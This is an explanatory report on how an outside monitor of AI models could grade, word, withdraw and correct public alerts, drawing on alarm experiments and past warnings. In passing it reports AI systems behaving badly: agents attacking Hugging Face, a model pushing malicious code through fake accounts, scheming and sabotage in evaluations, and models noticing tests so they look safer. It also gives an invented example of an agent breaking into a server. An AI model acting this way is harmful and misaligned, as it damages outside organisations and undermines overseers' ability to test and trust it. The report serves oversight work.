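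Surveys do not clearly show whom the public would believe. In a Pew Research Center report published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. In a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, Americans had the most confidence in university researchers and the US military to develop AI, at about 50% each. Neither result shows whose warning people would act on, and people may well trust a group to build something safely without trusting it to admit a mistake.

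### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is for a monitor to publish its access terms with every alert. It should state who chose the questions, what it asked for and didn't get, who could change the text, and what it received from the developer. METR disclosed most of this, which is why its critics could be so specific. Readers can use the terms to judge which conclusions to discount, but they still won't know what was in the missing records.

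Replication by a second team would help more, if that team has access to the evidence. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the Hugging Face attack with the model mainly responsible. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to that model, but a company could keep such a model in a sealed environment and let two approved teams run it there. The teams should also use different AI models to read the records. If both relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, they could make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other.

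A levy on developers could pay for monitoring without giving any developer control of the money. A regulator would set the rate and distribute the funds, so a company couldn't cut off a monitor that had criticized it. But METR depended on OpenAI mainly for records and computing, not cash, and the levy would have to cover those too. Analysis at METR's pace cost almost $70,000 a day.

Law could provide some protection. A monitor that signs a nondisclosure agreement and then sees something dangerous may have to stay silent or risk being sued. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of developers who report catastrophic risks, but an outside monitor isn't an employee. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", under which AI companies would promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. A contract could likewise let a monitor warn the public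 of an imminent danger, whatever else it had agreed to keep secret. These protections wouldn't oblige a developer to invite the monitor back, so one of the LessWrong commenters wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes and doesn't need an airline's permission.

A monitor can also build a track record by publishing probabilities and letting others score them. The usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A 5% forecast scores 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen and 0.9025 if it does.

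Scoring alerts about rare disasters would take far too long to show whether a monitor is accurate. Suppose the true chance of harm after each alert is 5%. A monitor that always forecasts 5% will average a Brier score of 0.0475, where lower is better, while a skeptic who always forecasts zero will average 0.05. It would take about 300 alerts to distinguish that difference clearly from luck, or a century at three alerts a year. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. The ICML paper proposes a simplified way to score early warnings using a published safety case about AI scheming.

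Monitors could learn how accurate their forecasts are much sooner by forecasting questions that will be settled within weeks. With each alert, a monitor could state the probability that a second team will reproduce the behavior, that the developer will confirm it within 30 days, and that someone will find another affected system within three months. Twenty alerts would produce sixty scored forecasts. A monitor that is good at these forecasts might still be bad at judging catastrophes. It could also improve its score by choosing easy questions, so someone else should choose the questions.

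## Levels, probabilities and instructions in the text of an alert

Even a monitor that forecasts very well has to put its forecasts into a form that people will act on. It can issue a yes-or-no alarm, choose from several levels or publish a probability, and it can add instructions to any of these. Laboratory experiments support giving a probability with a recommended action. The history of the US terrorism scale suggests that levels are of little use to people who don't know what to do at each one.

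### When a second level is worth having

A yes-or-no alarm suits a danger with only one sensible response. Users of an AI model usually have at least two, because they can take precautions and keep using it, or stop using it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that stopping costs 5 units and prevents a loss of 100. Precautions cost 0.5 units and prevent half the loss. If p is the chance of danger, the expected costs are:

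- Do nothing: 100p
- Take precautions: 0.5 + 50p
- Stop using the model: 5

Taking precautions has a lower expected loss than doing nothing when p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 1%. Stopping use has a lower expected loss than taking precautions when p is above 9%. The monitor could therefore issue a watch, meaning "take precautions", when p is between 1% and 9%, and a full alert, meaning "stop using the model", when p is higher. With a single alarm set at 5%, users would stop using a model that had a 5.1% chance of being dangerous. They would lose 5 units by stopping, but would have lost only about 3 on average by taking precautions.

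The extra level is useful only because people can respond to it differently. If precautions prevented just a tenth of the loss, both thresholds would be 5% and there would be no reason to issue a watch.

### Graded alarms in the laboratory

Engineers call a graded alarm a likelihood alarm system, because each level stands for a different chance that something is wrong. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) reports a test of three alarms on 44 students. The students did arithmetic while supervising a simulated chemical plant, where an automatic system checked 100 containers and raised 68 alerts. The students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container and could not check it themselves.

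| Alarm system | Alert | How often it was right | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students with graded alarms made fewer wrong decisions, and those with three levels made the fewest. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The students missed about as many faulty containers as before.

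Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that graded alarms may also protect trust. A yellow warning means only that something might be wrong, so people may not count it as an error when nothing is wrong. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. In the three-level system, the students answered every red alert and ignored nearly all the yellow ones, so the cry-wolf effect may have moved to the yellow alerts. The students may also have mentally reduced the three levels to two by treating yellow as the all-clear.

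Ignoring yellow was the right choice in this experiment. A missed fault lost participants as many points as an unnecessary repair, so a repair was worthwhile only if the chance of a fault was above 50%. If an AI model could cause a loss 20 times as large as the loss from stopping it, ignoring a warning that was right 18% of the time would be a serious mistake. People will probably take a monitor's highest level seriously. At the lower level, the monitor should ask for a small precaution and explain why it is worth taking even though the danger is probably not real.

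### Recommendations and probabilities

Bolton and Katok compared recommendations with probabilities in a game based on the cost-loss rule. In each of 100 rounds, students could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The cost was 25 tokens for half of the students and 75 for the rest. Everyone knew the loss would occur in about half the rounds. Without a forecast, the better choice (the default action) was therefore to pay if the cost was 25 and take the risk if it was 75.

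The students were in eight groups of 30. At each cost, one group received no forecast, one received the probability of a loss in that round, one received a recommendation to pay or take the risk, and one received both. The table shows how often students chose the action with the lower expected cost.

| Forecast | Default was better (cost 25 / cost 75) | Other action was better (cost 25 / cost 75) |
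|---|---|---|
| None | 70% / 77% | 28% / 22% |
| Recommendation | 87% / 86% | 68% / 62% |
| Probability | 78% / 81% | 94% / 88% |
| Both | 83% / 83% | 91% / 82% |

Recommendations were better at getting people to stick with their default choice, while probabilities were much better at getting them to change it. Giving both provided most of the benefits of each. An AI alert usually has to change people's default choice, because most will otherwise keep using the model. The closest comparison is the group with a cost of 75, whose default was to take the risk. When protection was worth buying, 62% of students bought it on a recommendation alone, compared with 88% of those who saw the probability.

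Bolton and Katok attribute the difference to false certainty. If a monitor simply tells people to pay for protection and no loss follows, the advice looks wrong, whereas a forecast of an 80% chance of loss already allows for one round in five without a loss. Students who lost faith in the forecasts fell back on their default, so errors reduced compliance only when the advice was to do something else. Stating the probability reduced this cry-wolf effect but did not remove it. The main regression implies that each additional error lowered the odds of following such advice by about 9% when students saw only recommendations, and by about 5% when they saw a probability.

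These errors were not all false alarms, since the researchers also counted losses that followed a forecast that favored taking the risk. If the probabilities were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as one of the paper's benchmarks implies, students with a cost of 75 would have seen about 28 of those losses and only about three unnecessary warnings. The result is therefore partly evidence that failing to warn of a loss makes forecasts less credible.

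In a second study, with 118 students, Bolton and Katok explained how they had worked out the recommendations. The explanation made the cry-wolf effect slightly smaller but did not clearly increase compliance. A monitor that publishes its method should still publish the probability.

The experiment differs from an AI alert in two important ways. Students knew that the stated probability was exact, while a monitor's figure would be an estimate. Students with a cost of 75 also needed protection only when the chance of a loss was above 75%, whereas a monitor might have to ask for action at 5%, which many readers would take as a reason to relax. It would help to put the number next to the advice and the reason for it, as in "a 5% chance, which is high enough to justify limiting the model's access today".

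A range such as 2% to 10% conveys uncertainty more honestly than a single figure. Words such as "unlikely" avoid false precision, but readers vary widely in how they interpret them. Bolton and Katok cite an experiment by David Budescu and colleagues in which combining words with numerical ranges made readers' interpretations more consistent.

There is little evidence from real emergencies to compare with these games. *A systematic review of the use of mobile alerting*, by Mowbray, Mills and colleagues, found only 22 studies of how phone alerts affect what people do or intend to do, and much of the data was poor.

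### The color-coded terrorism scale

In March 2002, the United States introduced a five-color scale for the risk of terrorist attacks. The scale rose from green, which meant low risk, through blue, yellow and orange to red. The government raised the national level from yellow to orange five times in 2002 and 2003. Federal agencies had lists of measures to consider at each color, but ordinary people had little idea what to do differently at orange.

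When officials did give advice, it was hard to tell whom it was for. During the orange alert of February 2003, they suggested that households keep duct tape and plastic sheeting in case of a chemical attack, and shops sold out. Nobody had told the public which places were in danger, and cities couldn't tell either, so many paid for extra guards and police overtime. In March, the US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending an extra $70 million a week on security.

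The government later used the scale more selectively. In August 2004 it raised the level only for financial institutions in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington, and named some of the buildings at risk. That gave their security staff something to act on, but the national level stayed at yellow, which meant as little as before. An official review in 2009 found that the public was at best indifferent to the system.

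The National Terrorism Advisory System, which replaced the color-coded threat levels in April 2011, has two kinds of alert. An "elevated" alert warns of a credible threat, and an "imminent" alert warns of one that is credible, specific and about to happen. Each is supposed to describe the threat, what the authorities are doing and what people should do, and to give an expiry date.

The new system corrected the main faults of the old one, but its threshold was so high that the government issued no alerts in the first four years. In December 2015 the government added bulletins about general trends in terrorism, and for years it replaced each expired bulletin with another. The bulletins contained more information than a color, but they brought back the permanent, unspecific warning that the 2011 reform was meant to end. A monitor of AI would also be tempted to say something when it is worried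 but has no specific danger to report. This is another reason to keep its alert format separate from ordinary reports.

### Graded schemes for AI

Several groups have proposed levels for AI risk, mostly to tell developers what to do. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses red lines for intolerable outcomes and yellow lines for early signs of danger. The lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release green-zone models with routine monitoring, while yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For red-zone models, developers should suspend development, deployment or both.

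The laboratory tested 18 models and put none in the red zone. None crossed the yellow line for hacking, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Those ratings are from July 2025, and models have become far more capable since. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. (Concordia AI is a social enterprise that helped write the Shanghai framework.)

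Zones like these can work as release rules even if most models are yellow, because each developer still has to add safeguards. They would work badly as public alerts, because if nearly every model is yellow for persuasion, customers can't use the color to choose between them. It would also soon mean as little as the yellow on the terrorism scale.

Alerts about open-weight models need different instructions, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts the zones for this case. A yellow rating leads to a staged or restricted release, and a red one to suspension. If a model turns out to be red after release, others have to respond, such as the platforms that host it and the organizations it might be used against.

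The framework's example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI. Security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI gave more people access through its own service, and finally it published the weights. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is a developer's favorable account of its own decision. The framework also recommends setting thresholds by an overall judgment of four factors, one of which is how much harm society can absorb. Outsiders would have trouble checking a rating made that way.

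Other scales sort incidents rather than models. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes five levels for signs that people are losing control of AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, which published the scale, level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 5 means that control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work. Level 4 includes measurable harm, strategic concealment and widespread incidents in real use. Two people could easily disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack belongs at level 4, because it did harm and involved some concealment but came from one company's tests.

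*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes six phases for a category of harm, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". The phase depends on the number of incidents relative to how much people use the systems. These phases suit ongoing problems, such as psychological harm to chatbot users, and a monitor could issue an alert when a harm moves from rare occurrence to rapid expansion.

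### Fitting AI into China's emergency system

Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for AI in each phase.

| Phase | Examples of proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safeguards that tighten as a model's dangerous abilities increase |
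| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests, and a watch by computing providers for models copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Restricting access to a dangerous model, and reports to regulators or the public |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that don't seek to blame anyone, and practice drills |

They mainly recommend that regulators require developers to have safety policies with capability thresholds. They focus more on preventing emergencies than on limiting the damage, and compare their aim to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so they say little about how to word a public warning.

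China already grades its public warnings about natural disasters from blue through yellow and orange to red. The law sets out what local governments must do at the different levels, which avoids one fault of the American terrorism scale. Official guidelines for generative AI also define four levels of severity, but for incidents rather than warnings. A minor incident can still justify a serious warning if it reveals a danger to many other users.

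In early 2026, Chinese agencies issued warnings that came close to public alerts about AI behavior. The national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, might misunderstand its instructions and delete emails or important business data. Regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to concern about data security. An industry alliance told organizations to monitor their agents in real time and shut down any risks they found. The warnings named the software and a specific failure, and different users got different instructions.

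### Who should do what

An alert about AI also has several kinds of reader, and the same instruction won't suit all of them. The work could be divided among them as follows.

| Reader | On a watch | On a full alert |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Save the logs, share them with the monitor and look for similar cases | Stop the activity or restrict the model, and contact anyone affected |
| Companies using the model | Limit its access to networks, passwords and records, and prepare a replacement | Stop the uses named in the alert |
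| Governments | Find out which essential services use the model, and share evidence with the monitor | Help those services switch, and use any legal power to restrict the model |
| The public | Usually nothing | Disconnect affected agents from email, bank accounts and files |

Companies should limit what an agent can access rather than just tell it to behave safely. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that safety reminders gave only superficial protection when agents picked up bad habits from their own memory and tools.

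The public usually doesn't need to do anything, and that is worth stating in the alert. Most of the traffic during Honolulu's tsunami evacuation came from people who didn't need to move, and an alert that doesn't say who is safe can lead people to make the same mistake. For an open-weight model, the alert should also address hosting platforms and likely targets.

### A specimen alert

Disaster researchers such as Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen recommend that a warning include its source, the hazard, the location, the time and the protective action. In a warning about an AI model, the version and type of use replace the location. The model, monitor and events in the following example are invented.

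> **WATCH: Larch 4.1 agents may enter outside systems without permission**
>
> Example AI Monitor, March 3, 2:00 p.m. UTC. The next update is due by 2:00 p.m. UTC on March 4.
>
> **Affected:** This watch covers Larch 4.1 when it runs as an agent with internet access, but not the Larch chat app.
>
> **Evidence:** During a software test on March 2, a Larch 4.1 agent used a password it had found to enter another company's server. Nobody had instructed it to. The server's owner confirmed the entry. The monitor has not yet seen the developer's logs, and a fault in the test may have contributed.
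>
> **Probability:** The harm is unlikely but would be serious. If users take no precautions, there is about a 5% chance (range 2% to 10%) that Larch 4.1 agents will cause more than $1 million in damage to outside organizations by April 2. There is about a 60% chance that a second team will reproduce the behavior by March 10.
>
> **What to do:** If you run these agents, today you should block outside connections they don't need, replace any passwords they can read, and save their logs. If you can easily switch to another model, do so until the next update. If you use only the chat app, you don't need to do anything.
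>
> **Withheld:** The monitor is withholding the server owner's name and the method of entry until the owner has fixed the weakness or until March 17, whichever comes first.

The 5% danger falls between the two thresholds calculated earlier, so the monitor issues a watch and asks most users only to take precautions. Outsiders can use the dollar figure and the dates to score both forecasts later, though the 5% will be hard to judge if users take the precautions.

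The 5% is the chance of damage anywhere. The risk for any one company is lower, so a bank shouldn't compare the 5% directly with its own cost-loss ratio. A monitor that knew roughly how many organizations used the agents could add an estimate of the risk to a typical user. With evidence from only one incident, it should probably say that it can't make that estimate yet.

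## Downgrading, withdrawing and correcting an alert

The invented watch on Larch 4.1 included a promise of an update within a day, and one of these updates will eventually have to end the watch. An alert can end because the danger has passed, new evidence makes the danger less likely, the alert was a mistake, or it expires and nobody renews it. A bank told only that the alert is over can't tell whether the model has become safe or was safe all along.

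| Ending | What readers should learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger has passed | What ended it, which precautions to drop and whether it could return | The end of Hawaii's tsunami advisory in July 2025 |
| New evidence lowers the estimate | The old and new probabilities, and what changed them | Asteroid 2024 YR4 |
| The alert was an error | That they never needed to act, what went wrong and what has changed since | Hawaii's false missile alert |
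| The alert expires | Whether anybody checked before it lapsed | WHO's temporary recommendations, if nobody renews them |

A monitor that changes an alert because it made a mistake will be tempted to attribute the change to new evidence, because only an error reflects badly on its work. An expired alert is the hardest to interpret, since the monitor may have retested the model and found nothing, or may have lacked the staff to retest it.

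New evidence can also make an incident look worse. At first, people believed that one or two AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. Six weeks after the attack ended, METR's investigation raised the number to about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A monitor that had closed its alert based on the first account would have had to reopen it.

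### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On January 13, 2018, a Hawaii Emergency Management Agency employee sent a public missile alert during a drill. The employee had not heard or understood that it was an exercise and believed a missile was coming, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The agency did not require a second person to confirm a missile alert. People across the state received the alert on phones and televisions, with instructions to seek immediate shelter and the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

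The times in the table come from MPR News (2018) and WEIS Radio's *Hawaii employee who sent alert ‘claimed to believe threat’ was real* (2018).

| Time | Minutes since the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 a.m. | 0 | The agency sends the alert |
| 8:09 | 2 | The agency tells the governor that it is false |
| 8:20 | 13 | The agency posts a correction on Twitter and Facebook |
| 8:22 | 15 | The agency has reached all the major broadcasters |
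| 8:24 | 17 | The governor, who did not know his Twitter password, shares the correction |
| 8:45 | 38 | The agency sends a correction through the alert system |

The agency knew almost at once that there was no missile, but it took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had never prepared a message for taking back an alert. Within about six minutes, staff stopped the system from sending the alert to any more phones, but people who already had it saw no change. Staff then had to write a correction and check with federal officials that the alert system was the right way to send it.

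The panic also slowed the correction. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which sets the rules for phone alerts, found that calls from the public overwhelmed the state agency's small staff and that senior officials could not reach each other because the mobile networks were saturated (quoted in NPSTC, *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*). McGinnis (2018) testified for the FCC in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that the delay had in turn made the panic worse.

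Officials expected lasting damage. FCC chairman Ajit Pai said that false alerts undermine public confidence and make alerts less effective in real emergencies, MPR News reported. Later research found a narrower effect. According to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, people surveyed about the alert by Sarah DeYoung and colleagues said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. They also wanted to hear a warning from several sources before believing it. The respondents were volunteers recruited through social media and email, and their predictions about their own behavior have not been tested in a real missile attack.

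If people mainly lose trust in the kind of warning that was wrong, an AI monitor's mistaken alert about a break-in might do little to reduce trust in its alerts about biological weapons. But the public may not separate AI dangers as easily as it separates missiles from waves.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, and soon found a small chance that it would hit Earth on December 22, 2032. The European Space Agency's (ESA's) *Will asteroid 2024 YR4 hit the Moon* gives its size as 53 to 67 metres across, large enough to severely damage a city. By February 19, 2025, ESA put the chance of an impact at 2.8%, and heise online's *Impact risk just over 3 percent* reported a slightly higher peak. ESA's figure fell to 1.4% and then 0.16% within a couple of days, and on February 25 it was 0.001% (ESA, 2025).

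The rise came from better measurements. Early observations left a long range of places where the asteroid might be on the day, and Earth lay somewhere within it. If every place in the range is equally likely, the chance of an impact is roughly

p = width of Earth / length of the range

Earth is about 12,756 km wide, so a range of 1.28 million km gives a probability of 1%. When new observations shorten the range to 425,000 km and Earth is still inside it, the probability rises to 3%. Once Earth falls outside the range, the probability drops to almost zero. (The real calculation gives more weight to the likelier paths.)

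Astronomers still could not have predicted the rise from 1% to 3%. If they had been sure the figure would go up, they should have raised it already. When the range shrinks to a third of its length, there is a one-in-three chance that Earth is still inside it and the figure triples, and a two-in-three chance that the figure drops to zero, so the average is still 1%. But asteroids whose figure drops straight to zero rarely make the news, so the public usually hears about those whose figure rose first. At 3%, there was still a 97% chance that the figure would end up at zero.

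ESA explained this before the estimate fell. When the estimate reached its record, ESA called the rise "an expected result" of learning more about the orbit and warned that it might keep rising. ESA's Richard Moissl said the probability was expected to drop to zero, according to CBS News' *Odds of asteroid YR4 2024 hitting Earth in 2032*. Scientific American compared the asteroid to a bullet fired at a paper target. As the forecast narrows from the whole sheet to the middle, the bull's-eye takes up more of the area where the bullet could land, even if the bullet will miss.

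ESA's closing notice, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, was equally clear. It explained that new observations had ruled out almost all of the orbits that led to an impact. The asteroid went from level 3 to level 0 on the Torino scale, which rates impact hazards from 0 to 10, and the international warning network ended its work on it. ESA dealt separately with the chance of a collision with the Moon. Nobody seems to have measured how the episode affected public trust, but ESA did not have to apologize, because it had always forecast that a miss was more likely than an impact.

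### Whether explanations and corrections work

Mackie claims that explaining a false alarm helps keep people responding to later alerts. This is plausible but poorly documented, since the claim appears in a short briefing note, PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, which cites no study for it. The note adds that people respond differently to one false alarm than to a series, and that explaining the alarms afterwards can make people more willing to accept even a series.

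A 2003 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues provides more direct evidence. Students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with help from an automatic detector. After seeing the detector make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. However, the explanation also increased trust in detectors that did not deserve it. An explanation could therefore restore trust in a monitor with a poor record, which is a reason to publish the record next to the explanation.

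A correction also has to reach the people who saw the original. Hawaii's agency could send one to the same phones, so the 8:45 message probably reached most of those who had received the alert. An AI monitor would depend on journalists and officials to pass on its correction, and they may have lost interest by then. Scientific papers are only a rough parallel, because their readers are experts and publishers label retracted studies. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider (2021) examined about 13,000 passages in the biomedical literature that cited a paper after its retraction, and found that only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction.

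Even people who read a correction may not fully change their minds. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies and found that corrections usually reduced the influence of false information without eliminating it. Most of those studies tested invented news stories, so the effect on a bank's security team could be smaller.

### When the model changes

Developers patch, replace and withdraw models, often within weeks, so an alert has to name the exact version it covers. METR (2026) did this well in its summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. It dated its observations to September 23, explained that another of its reports called the tested snapshot "Model 3 Early", and directed readers to that report, which was newer and better informed.

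Confusion about versions can make a sound warning look wrong. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic later released a different version, so anyone who had heard only that "Opus 4" was unsafe would have applied the advice to a model Apollo had not been describing. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares the two versions. The released version schemed half as often when testers gave it no particular goal or nudge, but its rate did not change significantly when they pushed it strongly toward a goal. Apollo was still unsure whether its advice had been too cautious, and promised more targeted recommendations in future.

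A developer's announcement of a fix is not enough to end an alert, and neither is one clean test. Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 10% chance that a patched model is still dangerous. A clean result from the hypothetical test used earlier, which catches 90% of dangerous models, would lower that chance to about 1.2%. If models often recognize the test, so that it catches only half of the dangerous ones, a clean result would lower the chance only to about 5.5%. Both figures are above the 1% threshold for a watch calculated for Larch, so the monitor should keep a watch in force in either case.

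Patching a model can make tests of it less reliable. After OpenAI trained o4-mini and o3 to scheme less, the share of samples in which they mentioned that they might be under evaluation rose from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3, according to Apollo Research, which cautioned that this could explain part of the drop in scheming. In October 2026, AISI (2026) published a study of why Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code on GitHub. AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they noticed they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

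A clean result can also come at a bad time. In an entry dated July 9, 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. Fortune dates the start of the attack on Hugging Face, in which Sol took part, to the same day. The two findings are compatible because Apollo was comparing models and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for its hacking test. But a monitor that ended an alert because of Apollo's result would have done so just as the attack was starting.

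Replacing a model may not remove the danger. AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6. The monitor should therefore test the new version separately and keep the alert in force for the old version as long as people use it.

A downloadable model may never reach the first ending in the table, because copies of the old version will stay on other people's computers even if the developer publishes a safer one. After the first few weeks, the monitor should turn its alert into a permanent entry in a public list, much as CISA keeps exploited flaws in its catalog. The entry could include a digital fingerprint of the affected files, so that companies can check whether they have them. This works only for exact copies, because a small change to the model's parameters produces a different fingerprint.

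### METR corrects a measurement

In March 2026, METR corrected its best-known graph. This is a well-documented case of an evaluator changing a published result, though it was not a withdrawn alert. The graph shows each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, and the correction lowered it to 11 hours 59 minutes.

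METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task that takes a human t hours is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software was supposed to choose the h and β that best fitted the test results. By mistake, it also penalized large values of β, which made the curves too flat. Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks. If β is 1, its success rate falls to 50% at 8 hours, but if β is 0.8, it doesn't fall that far until about 11.3 hours. METR (2026) reported that the mistake had inflated the horizons of strong models and tended to reduce those of weak ones.

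METR fixed the calculation on March 3. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has one line about it: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." The line does not give the old figures or show whether they were too high or too low. METR also posted about the correction on X, and on March 20 it published a long explanation that also covered other weaknesses in the method. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarized its winter work, mentioned "a modelling error correction" in half a sentence.

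Two days after the correction, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) used the new figure of about 12 hours. Cotra works at METR, so this isn't evidence that anyone outside METR noticed the correction.

The brief announcement did little harm, because the error was small compared with the uncertainty METR already reported. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Excluding tasks with public solutions would have lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, a bigger change than the correction. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new assessment in November. METR's updated graph included much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue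 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR had also published its code and data, so outsiders could look for further problems. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tried other ways of estimating how long the tasks take humans. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

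Some corrections are too extensive to record only as a log entry. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. It corrected about 135 problems, dropped about 12, and released the result as version 2. A monitor that repairs a faulty test should also give it a new version number, which makes it harder to compare old and new scores by accident.

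### Rules to adopt in advance

A monitor will find it easier to end an alert fairly if it sets the rules for doing so before its reputation is at stake in a particular case.

The monitor could give every alert an expiry date, perhaps two weeks away, so that a forgotten warning doesn't stay in force for years. Readers may take an expired alert to mean the model is safe. The monitor can reduce this risk by publishing a short notice when the alert expires, explaining whether it has retested the model. It should also require new evidence or a fresh review for each renewal, or its alerts will become as permanent as the US terrorism bulletins.

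The alert could state what evidence would end it. For the Larch watch, this might be the developer's logs and 300 runs by a second team without another unauthorized entry. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in 300 runs is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 clean runs would be good evidence that the rate in those tests is below 1%. But a developer that knows the exact tests can train the model to pass them without making it safer, so the monitor should announce the kind of test and the number of runs but keep the scenarios private. It also needs the freedom to keep an alert in force if something unexpected turns up, provided it explains why.

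A correction should be as prominent as the alert. The monitor can send it through the same channels, put the word "error" in the headline, and contact every journalist and agency that passed on the original. Hawaii's experience is a strong argument for writing most of the text beforehand. If the Larch watch had been a mistake, the correction might look like this:

> **ERROR: The March 3 watch on Larch 4.1 agents was a mistake**
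>
> Example AI Monitor, March 6, 10:00 a.m. UTC.
>
> The test's designers had given the agent the password and permission to enter the server, in instructions the monitor had not seen. Larch 4.1 did nothing wrong in this test. You can restore any connections you blocked because of the watch. From today, the monitor will read a test's full instructions before issuing a watch based on it.

A monitor can't make newspapers give a correction or downgrade the same space as the original story. Giving every small downgrade equal prominence would also add to alert fatigue. Equal prominence makes most sense for corrections of errors and for downgrades that let people stop doing something expensive.

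Finally, the monitor could keep a public log of every alert, with the version, the stated probability, what happened and which of the four endings applied. Unlike METR's one-line entry, each correction should give the old and new figures and the reason for the change. Critics will quote the failures out of context, and a monitor that fears this may issue fewer alerts than it should. The monitor would also be judging its own alerts, and could easily describe a false alarm as harm averted. An outside panel could decide the doubtful cases, and the log should have a category for alerts whose outcome nobody can determine.
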